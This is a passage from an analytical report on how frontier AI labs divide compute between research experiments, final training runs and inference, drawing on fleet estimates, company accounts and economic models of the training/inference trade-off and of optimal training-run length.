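If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more. DeepMind has the higher median for 2024, but its interval is so wide that this is weak evidence that it had more. SpaceXAI has the smallest total. Its estimate is also by far the most certain, because most of its chips were at two sites that anyone could photograph.

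The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running compute if the deployment lag was one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta fall to about 1.26 and 0.84 million, which makes the combined share 47%. The chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers could add a few percentage points. The five labs therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI also concludes.

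Google and Meta used or rented out much of the remainder. About 2.7 million H100e of their running chips did not serve their own labs, although some of these went to Anthropic and count towards its total. Smaller AI companies, users of openly available models, and work on video, biology and robotics accounted for more of the remainder. Sales to national projects outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Chinese buyers had Huawei's chips and legally imported Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e over 2024 and 2025.

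### Changes during 2026

Epoch AI's latest estimates of all five labs' compute are still for December 2025, but there are more recent observations of single sites. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e at the end of November 2026, more than five times as much as in December 2025. SpaceXAI can no longer use all of this itself, because it rents some of its compute to other companies. Google's contract for about 280,000 H100e began in October, and those chips are presumably at Colossus 2, because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. That leaves SpaceXAI with at most 1.2 million H100e, and the undisclosed amounts that Anthropic and Reflection rent would reduce this further.

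Anthropic's two largest known sites, the Indiana campus and Colossus 1, had about 960,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2026, around half of the 1.7 to 2.3 million that its spending implies. The Indiana campus is estimated to have grown to 818,000 H100e since then, but in the latest high-resolution image, from June, the generators and cooling for its two newest buildings were still unfinished.

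## How labs divide their compute: evidence from accounts

A lab's accounts show more about how it uses its chips than estimates of its fleet do, because companies usually record the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. A satellite image of the Indiana campus, by contrast, would look the same whether its chips were serving customers or training the next Claude model. The most useful figures are for OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They are all in dollars, and an activity's share of spending can differ a good deal from its share of chips.

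### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI took three figures for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on financial documents that OpenAI gave investors that September: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only part of the full cost, because OpenAI amortised it, spreading it over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Its breakdown follows, with the final training runs estimated separately.

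| Use | Cost in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other research compute | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Total | $6.8 billion | |

Doubling the charge gives a rough estimate of spending, because it assumes that OpenAI spread the cost over two years and that none of the $1 billion came from spending in 2023. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, a charge of $1 billion would mean $3 billion of spending. If it had spent $500 million on this kind of compute in 2023, half of that would be in the 2024 charge, and spending in 2024 would have been $1.5 billion. These alternatives don't change the overall result much, because total research compute stays between $4 billion and $6 billion, or 69 to 77% of all compute.

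The inference figure is also uncertain, since the documents relied on projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI considers $1.8 billion plausible because it would give OpenAI a margin of about 50% on revenue of $3.7 billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites another press report that put "inference compute and hosting" at $2.4 billion for the year. Using that figure lowers research's share of OpenAI's compute spending from 74% to 68%.

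### What the final training runs cost

Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025, assuming that a model comes out roughly a quarter after the spending on it. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 than about its training compute in FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the duration and the price to estimate the cost. The low and high values below are the 10th and 90th percentiles of Epoch AI's ranges.

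| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The midpoints are geometric, which suits ranges like these. They give:

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The estimate ranges from $130 million with all three inputs set low to $1.2 billion with all three set high.

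For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP first and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric midpoint, 2.2 × 10²⁵, would take about 21 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% utilisation and cost $44 million. The range for Sora Turbo, a video generator, spans a factor of 100, from about $2 million to $200 million at the same price per chip-hour. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 cost less to train because OpenAI presumably built them on GPT-4o or its smaller version. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30% of the base model's compute.

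Calculated this way, the other models add roughly $90 million, for a total of about $480 million, of which GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths. This total matches the 9.6% of research compute that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI. Even if every range were at its 90th percentile, the final runs would have cost about $2.2 billion, still less than half of the $5 billion of research compute. The claim that final runs took a minority of research compute is therefore much safer than the 10% figure.

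The final runs' share of research compute was probably somewhat higher than 10%, because Epoch AI priced those runs at market rates but compared them with what OpenAI paid. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged 214,000 H100e and supplied 1.9 billion chip-hours over the year, so a bill of $6.8 billion comes to about $3.60 per chip-hour. At that price, the final runs would have cost $820 million, or 16% of research compute.

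The remaining $4.5 billion or so would have paid for more than eleven further runs the size of GPT-4.5's. It covers experiments at various scales, the trial runs before GPT-4.5, synthetic data, basic research, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. Outsiders have no separate figures for these. The split between final runs and everything else also depends on which models OpenAI chose to release. If it had trained GPT-4.5 but not released it, the share of final runs would have fallen from about 10% to 2%, even though the computation would have been the same.

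### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 could have been a special case. Denain and Wu were able to check two other companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their spending on research compute. Both also publish most of their models, which makes their final runs easier to estimate.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
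| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final training runs, implied cost | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Final runs as a share of research compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu converted FLOP to dollars in the same way, using the speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. They assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and much less for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts uses the chips less efficiently. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a range of 5 to 20%, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $2.6 million in pretraining, and in reinforcement learning it costs $6 million using the main text's range or $19 million using the appendix's. The discrepancy hardly matters for models with little reinforcement learning,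 but it could matter a lot for newer ones.

In each simulated case, Denain and Wu applied one price and one utilisation rate to all of a company's models. This is sensible because a mistaken price would affect every model. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the results look more certain than they are.

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to estimate the model's training compute precisely, so Denain and Wu give a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for its cost, with a median of $18 million. Without any of the Hailuo models, final runs would take 12.2% of MiniMax's research compute, or about $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02 raises the share to about 16% at the low end of the interval and 48% at the high end. Denain and Wu defend their median by noting that Hailuo brought in a third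 of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is a weak guide to such an uncertain training cost.

A smaller problem is that the spending totals used as denominators may be too low. Z.ai's $216 million covers only compute it bought from other companies, so its final runs took a smaller share if it also did much research on its own machines. For MiniMax, a separate analysis by Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and its final runs took less than 22.6%.

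Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. A lab at the frontier has to try many ideas to find out which work at scale. A follower can learn the answers from papers and rumours, or by studying how a leading model behaves. It can also train on the leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Just knowing that something is possible also saves a follower some experiments.

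MiniMax fits this prediction, but only because of Hailuo 02, and Z.ai does not fit it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. A firmer result is that final runs took a minority of research compute at three companies whose budgets differed by a factor of 35.

The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to final training runs probably fell in 2025. Its research compute grew by at least half, while GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. If final runs had cost $480 million again, they would have made up 5 to 6% of that year's spending on research compute. However, OpenAI released other large models that year, and GPT-5.2 may have had a new base model, so the share may not have fallen that far.

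### OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025

OpenAI's split of compute between research and inference changed sharply in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues start from a press report that OpenAI's gross margin after inference costs was 33%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, this implies that inference cost about $8.8 billion. Subtracting that from the reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion leaves $7.5 billion for research, or 46% of the bill.

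Two other figures give a higher research share. An earlier projection put research compute at $9 billion, which would be 51% of the total if inference cost $8.8 billion. When Sevilla and colleagues divide staff costs, they assume that 40% of compute went to inference, leaving 60% for research. That 40% may be out of date, because they raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026. If $8.8 billion were 40% of the total, OpenAI's compute would have cost $22 billion, a third more than reported. The most reasonable reading is that research took about half of the compute, give or take a few percentage points.

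Sevilla and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025. This figure must include salaries and other non-compute costs, because $15 billion of research compute plus $8.8 billion of inference would greatly exceed the cloud bill. Treating it all as research compute would overstate the total by a factor of up to two.

The writer Ed Zitron later made OpenAI's audited results for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts total costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. That is only roughly consistent with a cloud bill of around $16 billion, because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies and paid Microsoft a share of its revenue. These figures don't help divide the bill between research and serving customers.

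OpenAI's spending on inference grew 3.7 to 4.9 times from 2024 to 2025, depending on which figure for 2024 is right. Its spending on research compute grew 1.5 to 2 times. Most of the additional money went to serving users.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from the company's December 2025 projections, as reported by The Information. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training its models as research compute. It calculates inference spending from the gross margin, as Sevilla and colleagues did for OpenAI. A 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implies that inference cost $2.7 billion, so research made up 60% of the $6.8 billion total.

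Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 puts all of this spending under one heading, "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of it went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving Claude customers. If those were the only two uses, research and development accounted for more than two-thirds.

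The table compares these splits with the others. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from Epoch AI's analysis of their accounts.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference for users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.5 billion | $8.8 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
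| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion | under $3.0 billion | over 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

As expected, research takes a larger share of compute at companies with few customers, such as Z.ai, which had revenue of only $27 million in the period. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic's research share apparently stayed above half while its revenue grew enormously.

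In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent less than $3 billion on serving and had $16.3 billion of revenue, which is at most about 18 cents per dollar. The ratio could have fallen by more than a factor of three in about a year, because newer chips and software make inference cheaper and Anthropic sold its most capable models at high prices. Some of the fall could also come from a difference in definitions, because the 2025 figure includes everything that reduced the gross margin, while the 2026 figure may cover only the chips that served paying customers. These two figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that Anthropic shifted compute towards research.

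For the third quarter, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the amended filing, gives compute and infrastructure costs of $9.863 billion but doesn't divide them between research and customers. If serving customers still cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, it would have accounted for at most 26% of the bill in the first quarter, 38% in the second and 31% in the third. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and allowing for the extra work per dollar raises that quarter's figure to about 33%. These are rough upper limits, and the third-quarter figure would be too low if Anthropic bought its expensive short-term compute mainly for customers.

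The filing also reports Anthropic's "compute efficiency", which is its revenue divided by its compute costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). This ratio rose from about 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 1.72 in the third. A ratio of 2.08 means that compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The remaining 52% is not the gross margin on serving customers, because the costs include research, as Sacra points out. A lab could therefore raise the ratio by running fewer experiments. The ratio also doesn't show how compute is split between research and serving customers.

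### Costs that could go in either category

Serving free users is OpenAI's largest expense of this kind. It cost about $4 billion in 2025, compared with $4.5 billion for paying users, according to press reports cited by Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI also seems to have recorded some of this cost as marketing. Its sales and marketing costs were reportedly $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly double those for all of 2024. That implies more than $1 billion for 2024, but an earlier report had put the figure at only $300 million. Sevilla and colleagues think the larger figures include inference for free users.

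An analyst who saw only the $4.5 billion for paying users and assumed that the rest of OpenAI's cloud bill was research would estimate a research share of 72% instead of 46%. The estimate for Anthropic could be too high for a similar reason, though probably by less, because Anthropic has concentrated on business customers.

OpenAI's figures also leave out the inference that Microsoft paid for. Epoch AI thinks this was significant in 2024 but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference. If it was half as large as OpenAI's own, research made up 65% of the combined total that year instead of 74%.

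Anthropic's costs should include the chips behind its sales on other companies' clouds. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and criticise the company for not disclosing how much it earns through each partner or pays each one. If Anthropic's compute costs did leave out the chips for 44% of its revenue, the 18 cents per dollar would become 33 cents, and about a third of the surprising fall in serving costs would disappear.

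Strauss and O'Reilly also want labs to report how many tokens they process for customers. Outsiders could use that number to estimate inference compute directly and compare the estimate with the accounts. The filing gives neither this number nor the share of Anthropic's contracted capacity that is already in use. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for the capacity once it arrives, whether or not customers need it. Researchers can presumably use some of the chips that customers leave idle, so a high research share could partly reflect an overly optimistic demand forecast.

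Synthetic data and reinforcement learning both count as research, but they make it harder to separate final runs from experiments. The 9.6% figure for OpenAI's final runs includes reinforcement learning for released models but not generating training data, which falls in the remainder. A lab that moved compute from pretraining to data generation would therefore seem to have smaller final runs and more "experiments", even if almost all the work went into one model.

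The cost of failed runs is hard to assign to a particular model. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to calculate what GPT-5 cost to develop, because it is unclear whether to include failed experiments or the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on. As an illustration, they counted the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, including staff, in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. Starting the count earlier would have given a much larger number.

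Spreading payments over several years also distorts the split between research and inference when spending grows fast. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research compute in one year and $4 billion in the next, and spreads each amount over two years. Its accounts for the second year will show $2.5 billion, which is 38% less than it spent. If the lab records inference spending in full as it occurs, the accounts will understate research's share.

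This will matter more for Anthropic in future. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the company used to buy cloud services and record the cost as capacity became available, but now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounts for it more like an investment. The change can have had little effect on the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million. In later years, some of the cost may appear as interest instead of compute, so the reported split could shift because the type of contract changed.

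### From dollars to chips

A lab that spends a third of its money on inference doesn't necessarily use a third of its chips for it, because it may pay different prices for the chips in each group. Anthropic's third quarter is an extreme case, because about half of its bill was for expensive short-term compute. Take prices of $1.45 per H100e-hour for the long-term half and $4.50 for the short-term half, which fall within the plausible range from Anthropic's total spending. Then suppose that customers accounted for a third of the bill:

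- If all of the customers' compute was short-term, they used 16% of the chip-hours.
- If all of it was long-term, they used 51%.

The true figure probably lies well inside this range, since both kinds of work must have used some of each kind of compute. Anthropic had a strong reason to use short-term compute for customers, because their demand is hard to predict and a shortage loses sales. If it did so, research's share of the chips was larger than its share of the spending.

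A lab's division of chip time also differs from its division of FLOP, because utilisation varies between workloads. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, whereas engineers try to keep the chips busy throughout a final run. Denain and Wu therefore expect other research to deliver fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs do. If OpenAI's final runs took 10% of the research budget at 40% utilisation, and everything else ran at 20%, the final runs would account for about 18% of research FLOP.

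This affects estimates of a lab's research compute that start from a known training run. In this example, multiplying the final run's cost by ten gives the right total cost, but multiplying its 10²⁶ FLOP by ten would overstate the total arithmetic, which is only 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip-hours are usually the better measure of how many experiments a lab can run, because a chip waiting for an engineer to fix a bug isn't available for another job.

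Labs may also use different types of chip for research and for serving customers. A lab may keep its newest racks for large training runs and serve customers on older machines. Or it may serve customers on the newest racks, which are especially good at inference, and train on older ones. These accounts don't show which chips go to research and which to customers.

### Coding agents inside the lab

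A growing part of the labs' inference serves their own researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers, had recently been doubling about every month. The estimate comes from a fitted trend whose growth rate can change at certain dates, so it describes only the most recent part of the period.

Willison (2026) describes a chart from an OpenAI report that shows the dollar value of the median researcher's daily AI use. It was near zero in February 2026, about $50 in April and $150 in June, then levelled off until some time in July before rising to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess to explain the rise is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a higher price per token, and compute could have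 grown more slowly than the dollar value.

Another reason API prices are a poor measure of computing is that the cost of similar work can vary widely. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Steinberger, whose 100 agents cost $1.3 million a month, or $300,000 after optimisation. Each agent cost about $13,000 a month before optimisation and $3,000 after, for what was presumably similar work. The median OpenAI researcher used $600 a day, or about $18,000 a month, which would pay for between one and six of those agents. API prices also include a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't pay on its own use.

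In August, this was still a small part of OpenAI's compute. If 4,000 people, about its entire staff at the end of 2025, had each used $600 a day, the total would be about $880 million a year, less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. This estimate could be too low if a few researchers ran very large numbers of agents, which could put the average well above the median. But most of the staff are probably not researchers, which would make the estimate too high.

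If the total kept doubling every month, it would reach $28 billion a year in five months, over half of the $50 billion. OpenAI could not give agents that much compute without taking it from experiments or customers, so growth will have to slow within months unless agents become much cheaper to run.

Agents also make it harder to interpret a split between research and inference. When a researcher asks an agent to test a new training method, the agent generates tokens while it plans the work and writes the code, then starts an experiment on other chips. Generating the tokens is inference and the experiment is training, but both belong under research in the accounts. A lab could therefore report the same research share two years in a row while moving a large part of it from experiments to agents. Estimating experiment compute in 2027 would require a separate figure for internal inference, which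 neither OpenAI's leaked accounts nor the reported split in Anthropic's filing provides.

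## What economic models predict about the division

Few labs have published accounts that show how they divide their compute, and those accounts cover only past years. Economic models can instead estimate the split by calculating which division would give a lab the most for its money and assuming the lab will choose something close to it.

### Why training and inference should cost about the same

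Epoch AI argues that cost-conscious labs should usually use similar amounts of compute for training models and for serving customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training took about three times as much compute per token as generating text, so training a model and serving customers for a year took similar amounts of compute.

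The argument starts from the fact that a lab can often reach the same performance in two ways. It can spend more on training to get a smaller model, or one that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer, which makes each use cheaper. Or it can save on training and let the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Suppose that ten times more training cuts inference by a factor of 10^a, with the same performance and the same customers. If the lab spends T on training and I on inference, multiplying training by k changes the total to:

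total = kT + I ÷ k^a

Raising training by 1% costs 1% of T and saves about a% of I. If the saving is larger than the cost, the lab should train more, and if it is smaller, the lab should train less. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = a × I

With a = 1, the lab should use the same amount of compute for training and inference. In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. Using ten times as much compute for training would cut inference compute to a tenth, so the lab would need 10 zettaFLOP for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

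With a = 2, training should take two-thirds of the total. If a lab that splits 300 zettaFLOP equally raises training by 26%, from 150 to 189, inference falls by 37%, from 150 to 95. The total falls to about 283, training is twice inference, and no further change in the split would reduce the total.

The equal split in this example costs only 6% more than the best one. With a = 1, a lab that spends four times as much on inference as on training still pays only 25% more than it needs to. Labs therefore have only a weak incentive to get the split exactly right, so the formula predicts a rough range better than a precise share. It predicts that one kind of spending will be ten times the other only if a is about 0.1 or 10.

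### How strong the trade-off is

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates the tradeoff between training and inference compute for several techniques. The simplest is to train a smaller model on more data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, so a smaller model uses less compute for each token it generates. Pruning removes the least important parameters and retrains the model. With repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at a problem and keeps the best, and a better-trained model needs fewer attempts.

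In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord compared charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. On a mathematics test, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

| Technique | Increase in training | Equivalent cut in inference | Implied a |
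|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Pruning, largest models tested | 5-fold | 10-fold | 1.4 |
| Fewer attempts at programming problems | 10-fold | 32-fold | 1.5 |
| More reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 0.5 |

The value of a also depends on where a lab starts. Epoch AI expects that cutting inference tenfold from the level of a model like GPT-4 would take 10 to 100 times more training on most tasks, so a is between 0.5 and 1. A lab could instead cut training tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more inference, which puts a between 1 and 2. A lab with many customers has probably already made the easy reductions in inference, so the lower range seems more relevant to OpenAI. It implies that inference should use one to two times as much compute as training.

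Ord's figure is less certain than the others. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the figure relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. In other, much smaller experiments, the same increase in compute improved scores more than twice as much with one training method as with another. A similar improvement at OpenAI would raise *a* for reinforcement learning from 0.5 to about 1.

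Epoch AI thinks that these exchanges, even in combination, can save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. If a lab had already used every method of reducing inference, its inference compute could keep growing far beyond its training compute.

### How long a training run should last

A second model concerns the length of a single run. A lab that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips, better methods and a larger budget. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated the best compromise. Suppose that chips, methods and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g, and that the lab can't upgrade any of them during the run. If the run starts L years before the deadline, its technology is worse than the deadline's by a factor of e^(gL), so:

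useful work ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this function is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. If the combined improvement is fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, or nearly nine months.

| Length of run | Starting technology, relative to the deadline's | Useful work, relative to the best length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 67% |
| 6 months | 50% | 94% |
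| 8.7 months | 37% | 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 94% |
| 24 months | 6% | 47% |

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs and estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, while chips do 1.35 times more computing per dollar each year. Together these make about a fourfold improvement a year, which limits the length of a training run to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. This calculation leaves out growing budgets, because a lab can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way. With the 2022 inputs, the limit was 6.5 months if the lab was locked into its initial budget, chips and methods, and 10.2 months if it could add chips but not change its methods.

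The speed at which methods improve is the least certain input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate of 3-fold a year for pretraining alone and two, of 3.5-fold and 10-fold, for the whole training process. With 10-fold progress a year and the same improvement in chips, the best length falls to 4.6 months.

The limit matters for forecasts because labs have increased their training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit were 4.6 months, runs would have reached it around mid-2025 on the same trend.

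After that, labs would have to get all further growth from more or faster chips. For example, if a lab had been increasing its training compute fourfold a year, with 1.4-fold coming from longer runs, its growth would fall to 2.9-fold unless it expanded its clusters faster.

The known runs are much shorter than nine months. With fourfold yearly improvement, runs as long as GPT-4's (just over three months) and GPT-4.5's (about four) would do roughly 70% and 80% of the maximum useful work. One reason for the shorter runs may be that OpenAI uses rented chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a lab that can rent enough chips does better to wait and then use more of them for a shorter time. Breakdowns and uncertainty about future progress also favour shorter runs. The model is therefore more useful as an upper limit on how long labs will train than as a prediction.

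### Comparing the predictions with the accounts

One can test the formula T = a × I by dividing a lab's training costs by its inference costs, which gives the value of a that would make the lab's split between the two the cheapest. The result depends on what counts as training.

| Company and period | Costs counted as training | Training ÷ inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final runs | 0.27 |
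| OpenAI, 2024 | All research compute | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | All research compute | 0.85 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All research compute | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | All research compute | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | All research compute | 20 |

OpenAI's inference in 2024 cost nearly four times as much as its final training runs but less than half as much as its research compute. The first comparison would mean that OpenAI trained its models too little, unless *a* was unusually low. The second would mean that it spent too much on training, unless *a* was unusually high.

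The derivation seems to support counting only final runs, because it is about giving a particular model more training. However, larger final runs may also require more expensive experiments and trial runs. If total research compute always costs ten times as much as the final run, each extra dollar of final training raises research spending by ten dollars, which the lab has to weigh against the saving on inference. The cheapest split then makes all research compute equal to a × I. If experiments cost the same regardless of the size of the final run, only the final run belongs in the formula. The actual relationship is presumably between these two cases, so the 2024 accounts are compatible with any a from 0.27 to 2.8.

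That range includes equal spending, but this only weakly supports the theory, because almost any split between 20% and 75% would have counted as support. Z.ai is the clear exception, probably because it was spending on research in the hope of having more customers later.

A comparison for a single model is less favourable. GPT-4o's final run cost about $44 million, according to the estimate in the previous section. If GPT-4o accounted for half of OpenAI's $1.8 billion of inference in 2024, serving it cost about 20 times as much as its final run. The ratio would still be nine at the top of the range for its training compute. Either OpenAI could have saved money by training GPT-4o more, or the research behind it has to count as part of its training cost.

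More elaborate models have not predicted the split any better. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy and has a planner divide compute between training and inference to maximise people's consumption over time. Its range for the trade-off is equivalent to a = 1 to 2. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), GATE's planner put 90% of compute into training in 2024, falling to 70% in 2028, whereas another forecaster, Dean, estimated that training took about 40% in 2024. Research took 74% of OpenAI's compute that year, and final runs took only 7%. GATE's planner probably trains so much because more capable models can automate more work in later years, a benefit that the simple formula leaves out.

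### What the models leave out

The formula assumes that a lab wants a given performance at the lowest cost, but competition may lead a lab to train a larger model than this would justify in order to have the best one on the market. In the other direction, *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models companies that charge more for inference than it costs them, so they earn more profit when a model reasons for longer. This gives them less reason to use extra training to shorten the model's answers.

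A limited supply of chips wouldn't change the best ratio of inference to training by itself, because a lab that wants the best performance from a fixed number of chips faces the same trade-off. But a lab chooses how much to train a model before it knows how many people will use it. If a = 1 and demand turns out to be four times what the lab expected, inference will use four times as much compute as training, close to OpenAI's ratio for final training runs in 2024. The lab can't quickly retrain the model so that it needs less compute to run, so in a shortage it has to turn customers away or take chips from research.

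Both economic models also assume that a lab trains an AI model once, then serves it. Labs that release updates every few weeks reuse most of the earlier training and can adopt new methods as they go, so there is no single starting date or deadline. GATE avoids this problem by treating training as continuous, but then the best length of a run no longer has a clear meaning. The nine-month limit would apply mainly to how long a lab should keep building on one base model before starting again.

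Frequent replacement also reduces the value of extra training, because each version has less time to earn back its cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. A lab that had spent heavily to make o4-mini cheaper to run would have benefited for only a few months.

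### Models of the experiment share

No published model satisfactorily explains why experiments take so much of a lab's research compute. The closest is in an appendix to work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a system's abilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods, and efficiency improves with experiment compute. In the long run, 1% more experiment compute raises efficiency by r%, so:

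effective training compute ∝ C × E^r

Here C is the compute for training and E is the compute for experiments. In a simple version of the model, a lab with a fixed research budget gets the most from it when E = r × C. The reasoning is the same as for training and inference.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of r ≈ 0.95 for OpenAI, which would give experiments 49% of research compute. The observed share in 2024 was about 90%, which would require r to be about 9. The model also assumes that compute is the only limit on better methods. In a version that includes human researchers, compute contributes only about a third of the research input, so the predicted share for experiments falls to about 24%, even further from the observed share.

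Part of the gap may come from accounting, because the observed 90% includes unreleased models and synthetic data, which could count as training in the economic model. Experiments can also make inference cheaper, a benefit the equation doesn't include.

Another reason, according to Epoch AI, is that labs need large experiments to test whether new methods scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes this in one version of its model, where progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run. If a lab has nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final run, it can run 90 tests at a tenth of full scale or 9,000 at a thousandth. When the final run grows, experiment compute has to grow equally fast for the lab to run the same number of tests at the same fraction of full scale. This could explain why the share stays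 high, but it doesn't predict what the share should be.

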